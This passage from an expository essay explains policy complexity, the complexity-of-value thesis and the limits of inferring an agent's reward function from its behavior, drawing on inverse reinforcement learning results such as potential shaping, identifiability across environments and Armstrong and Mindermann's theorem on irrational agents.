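The sum runs over all states s and actions a. P(s) is how often the state occurs, π(a|s) is the probability of the action in that state, and P(a) is how often the agent takes the action overall. If the agent always takes the same action, the complexity is 0 bits. If three states are equally common and each has its own action, the complexity is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

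Mutual information measures how much each action depends on the current state, while K measures how long the whole rule is. On the 10 by 10 grid, a patternless table of moves and a simple rule that uses all four directions equally often both have 2 bits of mutual information, although the table takes 200 bits to write down.

The reward-complexity frontier is the curve showing the highest average reward an agent can earn at each level of policy complexity. Suppose a person sees one of three equally common pictures and has to press the key that goes with it. A person who always presses the same key is right a third of the time, with a policy complexity of 0 bits. Being right 80 percent of the time takes only 0.66 bits, while being right every time takes 1.58, so the last few correct answers add the most complexity.

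The best policy for an agent with limited capacity has the form

π(a|s) ∝ P(a) · e^(β·Q(s, a)),

where Q(s, a) is the expected reward for the action in that state, and β is larger for agents with more capacity. When β is near zero, the agent mostly ignores the state and takes whatever action it takes most often. As β grows, it increasingly does what the situation calls for. So when such an agent makes a mistake, it tends to choose an action that is usually right elsewhere.

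To test this, Lai and Gershman ran an online experiment in which 200 people learned which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one task, two of the pictures had the same best key. People had two seconds to respond in one condition and one second in the other, with the same rewards. With less time, their policies became less complex and they earned less. Each drop was about half the standard deviation of individual people's changes between conditions. They also pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, where another key paid better, but they didn't make the reverse mistake more often.

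In one condition of another task, the same key was right for all three pictures, and two of the pictures also had a second key that was just as good. In the other condition, each picture had its own key. People used simpler policies and earned more when the pictures shared a key. They also preferred the shared key to the equally good alternative. A standard learning model without a penalty for complexity predicts no such preference.

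These results support the idea that people limit policy complexity, at least with three pictures and three keys. Several versions of the compression model fit the data about equally well, so the experiment provides weaker evidence about how people do it. The time limit also made people's choices for a given picture more random. A policy can therefore become simpler, in that it depends less on the state, while the record of key presses becomes harder to compress.

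The same mathematics can measure how much an agent has to remember about its goal. In *What do You Want to do Today?*, van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) consider an agent that moves through a grid of six rooms toward a randomly chosen cell. They calculate the mutual information between the goal and the next action, given the agent's current cell. This can't exceed 2 bits because the agent has only four possible moves, even if identifying the goal takes many more bits. The agent could do nearly 90 percent as well as the best policy while using as little as half as much goal information.

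An agent also doesn't need all the details of its goal at once. Van Dijk and colleagues compare this to a bee, which at first only has to choose a patch and can choose among the flowers when it gets there. On their grid, an agent in front of a doorway needs to know whether its goal is in the next room, but doesn't need to know where in the room until it is inside.

### Environments with few options

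An agent with unlimited capacity can still have a simple policy if its environment offers few choices. In a world with n states and m actions that lead to different results, a table listing the agent's move in each state takes at most n log₂ m bits, whatever the goal is. If m is 1, the agent has nothing to choose, so an agent with a 3,200-bit goal behaves just like one with no goal.

Van Dijk and colleagues found that agents often need less information about their goal in doorways than in the cells around them, because only two of the four moves are useful there. They also need less next to a wall, where one move does nothing. In the middle of the grid, where the goal could lie in any direction, they tend to need more.

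A choice contains information about an agent's goal only if the options differ in a way that matters to the goal. If a red button and a blue button have exactly the same effect, and the goal depends only on the state of the world, choosing between them can't serve the goal, so the choice contains no information about it. The choice would contain information if the goal included a preference for pressing the red button.

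A voter may have political views that would fill a book, but their vote in a two-candidate election conveys at most one bit of information. The voter's policy also covers how the voter would have chosen between any other pair of candidates, so describing it fully might take up much of the book.

### Are human values complex?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others have argued that human values are a goal with a very long description. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines this thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, so a few simple rules can't sum them up. According to Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an AI that has to do the right thing without learning anything more from people must have a utility function that contains a large amount of information.

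To make this plausible, Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, including life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. People sometimes try to reduce one item to another, such as by saying that freedom matters only because it makes us happy. But an agent that cared only about happiness and had enough power wouldn't bother with freedom, because it could make many brains and set them all to maximum happiness.

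The first of the argument's three parts is that human values consist of many independent facts. Suppose someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI, and the AI suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure center, and then a human in a simulated world. The person objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer adds something that the AI couldn't have worked out from the earlier ones.

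The second part is that no clever principle will compress these facts, which Arbital supports with the counting argument. Fewer than one in 10^23 strings of 1,000 bytes has a description even ten bytes shorter. But this only shows that a string chosen at random is hard to compress, and human values may be more like the digits of pi, which look random but have a short description.

In a discussion on LessWrong, one participant defended the argument as a default assumption. Brains contain a lot of accidental detail, so we would need strong evidence that it all adds up to a simple set of values. Another replied that much of the detail may have nothing to do with values. For example, a person with Tourette syndrome may have an urge to curse at random but would probably not count cursing among the things they really want. The length of a full description of human values therefore depends on which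 parts of human psychology belong in it.

The third part, fragility, is about how much value is lost if the description is slightly wrong. An AI with 950 of the 1,000 bytes might achieve none of the value instead of 95 percent of it, for example because the missing bytes contained the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy a good life. LessWrong compares this to dialing nine out of ten digits of a phone number correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90 percent similar to your friend.

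Arbital allows that human values might have low Kolmogorov complexity, because a very short program might find them by rerunning evolution until it produced a species like ours. But that program would need an absurd amount of computation and would create and discard billions of intelligent species. The thesis therefore can't rest on Kolmogorov complexity alone, and it concerns descriptions that someone could acceptably use. It also excludes instructions such as "find out what people want and do that", which is short because the information comes from the people in the environment.

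One commenter on the page doubted that the thesis makes much practical difference. The commenter argued that even if everyone were certain they only wanted as much diamond as possible, nobody should be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact definition of that goal. The reply was that complexity matters for small requests too, because someone who asks an AI to paint all the cars pink has to rule out filling the galaxy with pink cars.

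### Complex values and simple futures

Wei Dai's post *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* argues that a future shaped by complex human values need not be complex. He imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with orgasmium that matters far more to him than everything else. As long as he can't do this, he behaves much like anyone else. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up rather simple, although his values are at least as complex as ours.

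The alien's complete policy is still long, because it covers the situations in which he can't produce orgasmium and has to decide, say, how to treat a friend. Those situations never come up if he has unlimited power. So his goal and his policy are both complex, but what he actually brings about is simple.

Dai thinks something similar might be true of us, because most of our desires may be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy. Suppose an agent has 20 values. Nineteen are worth 100 points each and need one galaxy apiece, and the last is worth one point for every galaxy devoted to it. With a billion galaxies, the agent spends 19 on the first group and uses the other 999,999,981 in the same way, to satisfy the last value. If our values are like this, we could get almost everything we want from an AI that had only the last value.

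This conclusion conflicts with fragility, and which one is right depends on how values combine. Dai's suggestion requires values to add up, so that leaving one out loses only what that value would have contributed. If they multiply, a missing value can ruin the rest. LessWrong gives the example of a future with everything we value except novelty, in which people might replay a single optimal experience forever. Someone who finds that future worthless thinks that novelty multiplies the value of experiences. If values multiply, each galaxy would have to reflect many of them at once, and the outcome would be complex.

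Dai added that simple values needn't lead to simple outcomes either. When Tim Tyler pointed to the engineering that orgasmium would require, another commenter asked him to imagine a button that filled the universe with it instantly, and said that most people don't value the complexity of machinery for its own sake. Tyler dismissed the button as a fantasy, but it helps to separate behavior from outcome. An agent with the button could produce with one simple movement the same universe that might otherwise require it to cross galaxies and fight off rivals. Simple behavior can also accompany a complex outcome. A caretaker whose only goal is to leave a forest as it is may have nothing to do, though the outcome is as complex as the forest.

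## What does the behavior of a rational agent reveal about its goal?

Many goals lead to the same behavior, so watching an agent can at best narrow down the candidates. Even an observer who knows the environment and the planner (the agent either always acts optimally or randomizes in a known way) and sees the complete policy, not just one trajectory, cannot fully determine the goal.

### Which rewards fit a policy

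Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone who observes optimal control can recover the costs that the controller is minimizing. Economists took up similar questions in the 1970s. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the problem its modern form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which characterizes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the result as follows. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R exactly when, for every action a,

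(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the reward for each state. P_a is a table whose row for state s gives the probability of each next state after action a, and P_π is the same table for the actions that π takes. V lists the total discounted reward that the agent can expect from each state if it follows π. Each total is the reward now plus γ times the expected total from the next state, so V = R + γP_πV, which gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R. The inequality therefore means that in every state, the action π takes leads to a next state at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would.

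For example, suppose three rooms A, B and C form a ring. In each room the agent can stay or move on, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. The discount factor γ is 1/2. The agent moves on from A and B and stays in C. If r_A, r_B and r_C are the rewards for a step spent in each room, the inequality reduces to two conditions:

- r_C is at least r_B.
- r_A is at most the average of r_B and r_C.

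Rewards of 0, 0 and 4 satisfy both conditions, but so do rewards of 2, 1 and 4, or rewards of −100, 0 and 1. If two reward functions satisfy both conditions, so does their sum.

A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes the left-hand side of the inequality zero. Requiring the policy to be uniquely optimal rules out this all-zero reward, but still allows rewards of 0, 0 and one millionth.

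Ng and Russell's algorithm therefore needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. It favors rewards that make the policy's actions beat the next-best actions by a wide margin, and its penalty for large rewards favors functions that are zero in most states. Amin and Singh call such rules heuristics. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also selects a reward by assuming a simple structure, either sparsity or low rank. A simple goal returned by such an algorithm is weak evidence that the agent's goal is simple, because the algorithm favors simple goals.

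Ng and Russell justified inverse reinforcement learning by calling the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A reward function is succinct compared with a full table of moves. But given the environment and the planner, a goal that makes a policy uniquely optimal can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy, whose length is the policy's Kolmogorov complexity. Fitted reward functions can also be long in practice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is the largest published application, in which Google Maps learned travelers' route preferences from 110 million trips. The reward function had 360 million parameters and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

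The stronger part of the claim is that goals are transferable. A policy only covers the environment it was made for, but we can use a goal to predict what the agent will do when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and with little variation, so past behavior alone can't show how people would respond to a lower tax. Economists estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and then computed what people with those preferences would do under other tax rates. Such predictions can be wrong if the inferred goal fits the observed behavior but isn't the agent's actual goal.

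### Potential shaping

One way to change a reward function without changing the best behavior is potential shaping. We give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward R for a step from s to s′ with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the goal in the three rooms is "be in C", with 4 points for each step spent there, and the potentials are 20 for A, 0 for B and 16 for C. The totals in the table assume that the agent acts optimally after the choice shown.

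| Choice | Original reward | Original total | Shaped reward | Shaped total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 1 | −10 | −19 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | 2 | −20 | −18 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Move from B to C | 0 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Stay in C | 4 | 8 | −4 | −8 |
| Move from C to A | 4 | 5 | −2 | −11 |

The agent should still move on from A and B and stay in C, even though the shaped rewards look like a quite different goal. The penalty for leaving A is twice the penalty for staying, and staying in C has a larger penalty than leaving. Shaping lowers both totals in A by 20 and both totals in C by 16, and doesn't change the totals in B, so the better choice is the same in all three.

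The same thing happens for any potentials, because the extra rewards along a trajectory cancel:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

Shaping changes the total reward of every trajectory from s₀ by the same amount. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the optimal policies. They also proved, conversely, that any change to a reward function other than shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number can lead to worse behavior, unless we know more about the environment. In a single known environment, many other changes are harmless, as the rewards of −100, 0 and 1 show.

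### What an agent's randomness reveals

An agent that always takes the best action shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent that randomizes can reveal more. Many researchers assume that the agent maximizes its reward plus λ times the entropy of its choices, which measures how unpredictable they are. Such an agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) is the expected total after taking action a in state s. Rawat and Rust explain that economists get the same formula by assuming that people always choose what they like best, but that their likes include passing whims the observer can't see.

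If the agent goes left 88 percent of the time and right 12 percent of the time, the natural logarithm of the ratio is about 2, so going left is worth about 2λ more than going right. A zero reward no longer fits every policy, because an agent with that reward would take all actions equally often.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for every reward function that fits such a policy:

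f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′) + v(s)

The sum runs over all next states s′, and T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. The function v can assign any number to each state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward function that fits, and v(s) is then the total reward the agent can expect from s, including the entropy bonus. Changing v amounts to potential shaping with the opposite sign.

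So the observer can learn everything about the reward except one number per state. On the 10 by 10 grid, a reward function has 400 entries. The policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so it leaves the 100 values of v undetermined.

Setting v to zero everywhere gives f = λ log π. Rawat and Rust call a version of this the trivial estimator. It fits the policy perfectly by assuming the agent values each action only for its own sake. For randomizing agents, it is the counterpart of the goal "do what π does". Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly make a similar assumption, that the agent doesn't look ahead.

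This ambiguity arises whatever the algorithm, and in large problems as well as small ones. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces the result to 2002 econometrics work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to much more general sets of states and actions, including continuous ones. Even there, behavior determines the reward only up to shaping and changes to the reward in situations that have no chance of occurring.

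Researchers often arrive at a single reward function by adding an assumption, such as that one action in each state has a known reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that this kind of assumption selects one reward function from the family that fits the behavior. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumption is wrong, the estimated reward can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

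### Watching an agent with a deadline

If the agent has a deadline, observing it in one environment may be enough to infer its goal. On the last step, its choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known final reward. One step earlier, its choice also depends on where it will be for the last step, and so on for earlier steps. If the reward function stays the same throughout, an observer can use the changes in the agent's behavior to separate its immediate rewards from the future rewards it expects.

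*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) works out when this succeeds for agents that randomize in the way described above, if the same action in the same situation always has the same result. When the agent can get from any situation to any other and the deadline is long enough, the observer can determine the reward up to an added constant if and only if the environment is aperiodic, meaning that no number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all its loops.

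A checkered board on which every move changes the color of the agent's square fails this test, because every loop has an even length. Suppose we add c to the rewards on white squares and subtract c/γ from those on black squares. After discounting, the change on each white square cancels the change on the black square that follows. The total discounted rewards of all trajectories of the same length from a given square then change by the same amount, so the agent behaves as before.

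Such an environment is aperiodic if there is at least one place where the agent can stay still. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in a maze to let the mouse stay put. The 10 by 10 grid is aperiodic because an agent that moves into the outer wall stays where it is. A related theorem by Cao and colleagues implies that a deadline of 19 steps is enough if the agent starts in a corner and the observer knows the final reward, since the farthest cell is 18 moves away.

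Randomness can still hide part of the goal. Kim and colleagues describe an environment in which the next state is completely random, whatever the agent does. Even if one state were worth 10 points more than the others, the agent would behave as if they were all equal, because it can't make that state more likely.

### How new environments narrow the candidates

An observer who can't rely on a deadline can watch the agent in a different environment. Suppose someone reverses the ring, so that moving on leads from A to C, from C to B and from B to A. The rewards in the table don't change, because each belongs to a room and a choice ("stay" or "move on"). The agent with the original rewards still moves on from A and B and stays in C, but the agent with the shaped rewards now stays in A and B and moves on from C. The two agents were indistinguishable in the first ring, but an observer could tell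 which of the two goals either agent had by watching it in the reversed ring.

Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward of a randomizing agent up to an added constant, provided that the environments are "value-distinguishing". To test for this, we look for functions w and w̃ such that, for every state and action,

w(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ T̃(s′|s, a) w̃(s′),

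where the symbols with a tilde belong to the second environment. The left side is a change to the reward that the agent's behavior can't reveal in the first environment, and the right side is one that it can't reveal in the second. The environments are value-distinguishing if the two sides can agree only when w or w̃ is constant.

The two rings pass. Staying in a room has the same effect in both, so w and w̃ must be equal. Moving on from A leads to B in one ring and to C in the other, so w must be the same for B and C. Moving on from B leads to C in one ring and to A in the other, so w must be the same for all three rooms.

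If someone had changed only the exit from A, so that it led to C, the equations would make B and C equal but wouldn't determine A, so part of the goal would stay hidden. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the general case, in which a second environment doesn't fully reveal the goal because one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward.

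On the 10 by 10 grid, the test has 400 equations for 200 unknowns, so two environments will usually pass if the effects of the actions differ enough. A change in the agent's patience can also be enough, and in the three rooms it would work without any change to the exits. In practice, the observer has to estimate the policies from data, and Cao and colleagues note that if the environments barely pass the test, small errors in those estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

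Amin and Singh consider agents that don't randomize, with a reward for each state. Their observer can rearrange the environment at will and proceeds in two stages:

1. To find the agent's favorite state, the observer pairs up the states and lets the agent choose between staying in one and switching to the other. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so each round halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the least favored state in the same way.
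2. In every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. Adjusting p shows how the state compares with the two extremes, and again one environment can test all the states at once.

With 100 states, the two stage-one searches take 7 rounds each, and another 7 rounds of gambles determine the value of every state to within a hundredth of the difference between the worst and the best, for a total of 21 environments. In general, the number of environments grows only logarithmically with the ratio of the number of states to the permitted error.

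Few observers have this much control, so Amin and Singh also tried a more realistic task, placing walls in a 10 by 10 maze. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. They first estimated the rewards from one maze at a time, testing 100 random mazes with a range of penalties for large rewards. Even with the best combination of maze and penalty, the estimates were off by more than 5 points on the worst square, on average. They then had an algorithm choose a series of mazes, each intended to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, and found that this identified the rewards effectively.

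How we write the goal also affects what new environments can reveal about it. In the reversed ring, rewards depended only on the state and the action, not on where the action led. If rewards can also depend on the next state, the agent receives γΦ(s′) for whichever room it enters, so shaping still leaves its optimal behavior unchanged when the exits change. New exits then never reveal the shaping, although a change in the agent's patience still can.

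### When the ambiguity matters

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which of the rewards that fit an agent's behavior is the true one. Skalse and colleagues compare which rewards remain possible given different kinds of data. They assume unlimited data from one environment and rewards that can depend on the next state.

| What the observer knows | What stays open |
|---|---|
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change to the reward that keeps the same actions optimal |
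| The action probabilities of a randomizing agent | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible results of an action |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, the scale of the rewards, and steps that the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of short pieces of trajectories | Only rewards for steps that can't happen |

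The noisy comparisons in the last row reveal more than perfectly reliable ones would. If a judge picks the worse option more often when the options are close in value, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the difference is.

Almost any of these sources is enough if the observer only wants to find the best policy for the same environment. The main exception is reliable comparisons. They show the order of outcomes but not how much better one is than another, which matters when the agent has to take risks.

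Predicting an agent's behavior in a changed environment requires much more information about its goal. Suppose an action opens a red or a blue door with equal probability. One agent values the red door at 10 points and the blue at 0, and another has the opposite preference. The action is worth 5 points on average to both, so they behave alike. If the red door becomes nine times as likely as the blue, the action is worth 9 points to the first agent and 1 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on an action's result, as they do here, a reward function that fits the agent's behavior perfectly in one environment can give any average reward to actions whose results have different probabilities in another.

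Rawat and Rust, however, cite work showing that some predictions about changed conditions are the same for every reward that fits the behavior. For example, suppose the randomizing agent in the three rooms starts receiving a known bonus for staying in C, while the exits stay as they are. The fitting rewards differ only by shaping, and adding the bonus to each preserves those differences, so the predicted response is the same for all of them.

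*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (October 2026) applies the same thinking to games with several players. It looks for a reward that leads to approximately the same best responses, rather than a player's exact reward, partly because the error in the exact reward can be very large when the player hardly ever takes some actions. Even such a reward can be impossible to find if the observer only sees one fixed pair of policies.

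### How complex can the hidden goal be?

Potential shaping can make the goal behind a policy arbitrarily complex. Suppose the potential of room A is a patternless number N with a million digits, and the potentials of B and C are zero. The shaped reward for staying in A is then −N/2. A short program can recover N from this reward, so the reward function's Kolmogorov complexity is at least about 3.3 million bits. An agent with this goal would still walk to C and stay there, and adding another million digits to N would not change its behavior.

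Behavior sets a lower limit on the complexity of the agent's goal, since a goal for which only one policy is best can't be much simpler than that policy. An agent that randomizes as Cao and colleagues assume always has just one best policy. The goal λ log π fits the behavior and is about as simple as the policy π (if λ is simple), so an observer can estimate the complexity of the simplest goal that fits. The agent's actual goal may be that one or any more complex goal that also fits.

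An upper limit on the goal's complexity has to come from something other than the agent's behavior. For example, the 3,200-bit limit on the grid's reward tables came from assuming that rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 255.

New environments can supply an upper limit, up to an added constant. If a randomizing agent's policies π and π̃ in environments E and Ẽ determine its reward, a program can solve the equations and print the reward function, shifted so that its lowest value is zero. Apart from the bits needed to specify λ and the discount factors, its complexity is then at most

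K(π) + K(π̃) + K(E) + K(Ẽ) + O(1).

This limit depends on knowing the planner. It also leaves out the added constant, which could be a patternless number with a million digits.

Amin and Singh would answer that the constant isn't part of the goal. They call two reward functions behaviorally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment, and argue that such functions aren't really different. An agent would act the same way whether we counted its rewards in dollars or cents, or gave it an extra dollar at every step no matter what it did. For rewards that depend only on the state, they prove that changes of scale and added constants are the only differences that never affect which policies are optimal. We can therefore rescale every reward function that isn't constant so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and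 4 become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

A short program can rescale any version of a goal into the standard version, so the standard version is never much more complex than the others. If we measure a goal's complexity by its standard version, multiplying all the rewards by a patternless number no longer makes the goal complex.

This reply is convincing for differences that never affect behavior in any environment, but it doesn't cover differences that just don't show in the environment being observed. The agent that wants to be in C and the agent with the shaped rewards act alike in the first ring but do opposite things in the reversed ring, so it would be wrong to say they have the same goal. Even Amin and Singh's definition needs an exception for an agent whose reward is zero everywhere. Such an agent may do anything, including imitating an agent with a real goal, so no series of experiments can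 rule out that an agent's reward is zero everywhere.

Two rewards with the same optimal policy can also affect an agent differently while it is learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Eric Wiewiora proves that a learner given shaped rewards makes the same updates as one given the original rewards but started with the potentials added to its estimates of each action's value. So if two learners start with the same estimates but only one receives shaped rewards, they may behave differently until they have found the best policy.

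Economists also care which reward is the true one because they use estimated rewards to judge how well off people are. If both agents start in room A of the first ring, the one with the original rewards collects 2 points in total and the one with the shaped rewards collects −18. The two agents do the same things in the same rooms, but if these totals measure well-being, the agent with the shaped rewards is much worse off.

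## What changes when the agent may be irrational?

A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline and expects it to take two weeks. The student loses sleep trying to finish and misses the deadline anyway. The natural conclusion is that the student wanted to finish on time but underestimated the work, a mistake psychologists call the planning fallacy. An observer who assumes that people do roughly what serves their goals might instead conclude that the student wanted to stay up late and then fail. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show how an observer who is wrong about how someone plans can misread what they want.

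Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can infer when both the goal and the planner are unknown. The observer has to find a decomposition of the agent's policy π, meaning a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. They assume the observer already knows the environment and the complete policy, so watching for longer would add nothing.

### Any goal fits any behavior

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves, as its first theorem, that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses an indifferent planner, which returns π whatever the goal. Behavior alone therefore doesn't rule out any goal. New environments can reveal a rational agent's goal, but they don't help here, because an indifferent planner can return whatever the agent does in each of them.

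On the 10 by 10 grid with whole-number rewards from 0 to 255, a planner assigns one of the 2^200 policies to each of the 2^3200 goals. For any given goal, exactly one in every 2^200 planners assigns it the policy that the observer sees. This fraction is the same for every goal, so if all planners are equally likely, seeing the agent's whole policy gives the observer zero bits of information about its goal. To learn anything about the goal, the observer has to consider some planners more likely than others. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

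Their second result concerns an assistant that wants to serve the person's goal without knowing what it is. The regret of a policy is the best expected total that any policy could achieve, minus the total that this policy achieves. Whatever policy π the assistant follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)).

So there is always some goal for which the assistant's performance is at least half as bad as the worst possible performance for any goal. Tom Everitt and colleagues had already proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for agents with an unreliable reward signal.

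The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. A policy that earns V under R earns −V under −R. The proof uses the R for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart, with totals M and m. If the assistant earns V under R, its regret is M − V. Under −R the best possible total is −m, so its regret is V − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest possible regret, so at least one is half of that or more. For example, if M is 10 and m is −10, an assistant that earns 4 has a regret of 6 if the person wants R and 14 if the person wants the opposite.

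This result concerns the worst case, however unlikely. The proof would not apply to an assistant that could rule out −R, but nothing in the person's behavior rules it out.

### Three simple but useless explanations

Computer scientists call results like these no-free-lunch theorems, and the usual way around them is to prefer simple hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that Occam's razor doesn't eliminate the indifferent planner, even though that planner seems contrived. They consider three degenerate pairs, built from the reward function R_π (1 for doing what π does, and 0 otherwise) and a greedy planner, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. They also define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R).

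| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the student |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Zero everywhere | The student wants nothing and just behaves this way |
| Greedy | R_π | The student wanted to do each thing they did, including missing the deadline |
| Anti-greedy | −R_π | The student disliked everything they did and always picks what they like least |

All three produce exactly the student's behavior. To show that they are also nearly as simple as any explanation can be, we start from the simplest pair that produces π, whatever it is:

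1. Take the shortest program that outputs this pair (p, R).
2. Add an instruction to apply p to R, which gives a program for π.
3. Add a few instructions that turn π into the indifferent planner or into R_π, and attach the zero reward or the greedy planner. For the third pair, also put a minus sign in front of both parts.

The added instructions are the same for every policy, so each degenerate pair is at most a constant c longer than the simplest pair.

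The size of c depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make it enormous. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore call a language c-reasonable if none of these conversions adds more than c bits to a pair. They rely on intuition for how small c has to be, on the grounds that ordinary languages can express each conversion in a few lines.

The constant c matters because under the Solomonoff prior, a pair that is 50 bits longer than another is 2^50 times less likely. The theorem shows that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length, but a better explanation could still be up to c bits shorter, and the prior, applied strictly, would then heavily favor it.

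A similar argument applies to any decomposition, including the one we would consider correct. If (p, R) produces π, then so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Adding or removing the signs takes only a few instructions, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. The difference may be zero in some cases, because in most languages the instruction to pick the lowest-scoring action is as long as the instruction to pick the highest-scoring one.

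### How much of the complexity belongs to the goal

Any pair that produces π contains enough information to compute π, and the degenerate pairs contain hardly anything else. Therefore

K(π) − O(1) ≤ K(simplest pair) ≤ K(π) + O(1).

The total complexity of the simplest explanation is thus about the same as the complexity of the behavior, but it can be divided between the planner and the goal in any proportion. Suppose the agent on the grid follows a patternless table of 200 bits. With the indifferent planner, the goal has almost no complexity and the planner has about 200 bits. With the greedy planner, it is the other way around. Some people suggested to Armstrong and Mindermann that the planner and the goal in a sensible pair should have comparable complexity. They replied that an agent could be indifferent in some states and greedy in the rest. If the grid agent follows fixed habits in the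 left half and greedily pursues R_π in the right half, the planner and the goal have about 100 bits each.

A complex policy that is uniquely optimal for a rational agent in a simple environment is evidence of a complex goal, but only because the planner is also simple. If the planner may be as complex as the policy, the lower bound on the goal's complexity, K(π) − K(E) − K(P) − O(1), can drop to zero or below.

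Occam's razor limits how complex the goal can be. Without it, we could combine the indifferent planner with a reward function that contains a patternless million-digit number. That pair is millions of bits longer than necessary, so a preference for simple pairs rules it out. In any pair close to the minimum, the goal can't be much more complex than the policy. An observer relying on simplicity alone can therefore conclude that the goal's complexity is between nearly zero and roughly K(π).

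Reversing the sign of a goal changes its complexity by at most a few bits, but it turns the best outcome into the worst. So an observer who knew exactly how complex an agent's goal was could still mistake the goal for its opposite.

Counting running time doesn't help much. The indifferent planner takes about as long as π. The greedy planner is slower because it has to check the reward of every action, and each check of R_π runs π once. On the grid this means running π four times per move, which adds only two bits to Levin's measure Kt. The difference is larger for a measure that adds the running time itself instead of its logarithm. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid the repeated runs by having the planner read the reward function's program, detect that it contains π, and run π just once, though they only sketch the proof.

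### Is the reasonable explanation more complex?

The degenerate pairs are about as simple as the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also informally conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than these, and they give three arguments for this.

Human biases are complex. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable decomposition has to specify how strong such effects are in every situation.

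The standards for judging rationality also vary. Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choice is rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. A particular decomposition therefore seems to contain information about whoever made it that isn't in the observed person's policy. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer goals from behavior without finding one.

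In the version that they submitted to the conference, the authors had built the extra complexity into a formal theorem as an assumption. A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's submission objected that the assumption was strong and that the paper did not justify it, although the authors' response later persuaded the reviewer that it was plausible. The status of the claims in the published version is as follows:

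| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any reward function fits any policy under some planner | Proved |
| For some goal, the assistant's regret is at least half the maximum | Proved |
| The degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| (p, R) and (−p, −R) differ by at most c bits | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| The degenerate pairs stay near the minimum when running time counts | Proof sketched |
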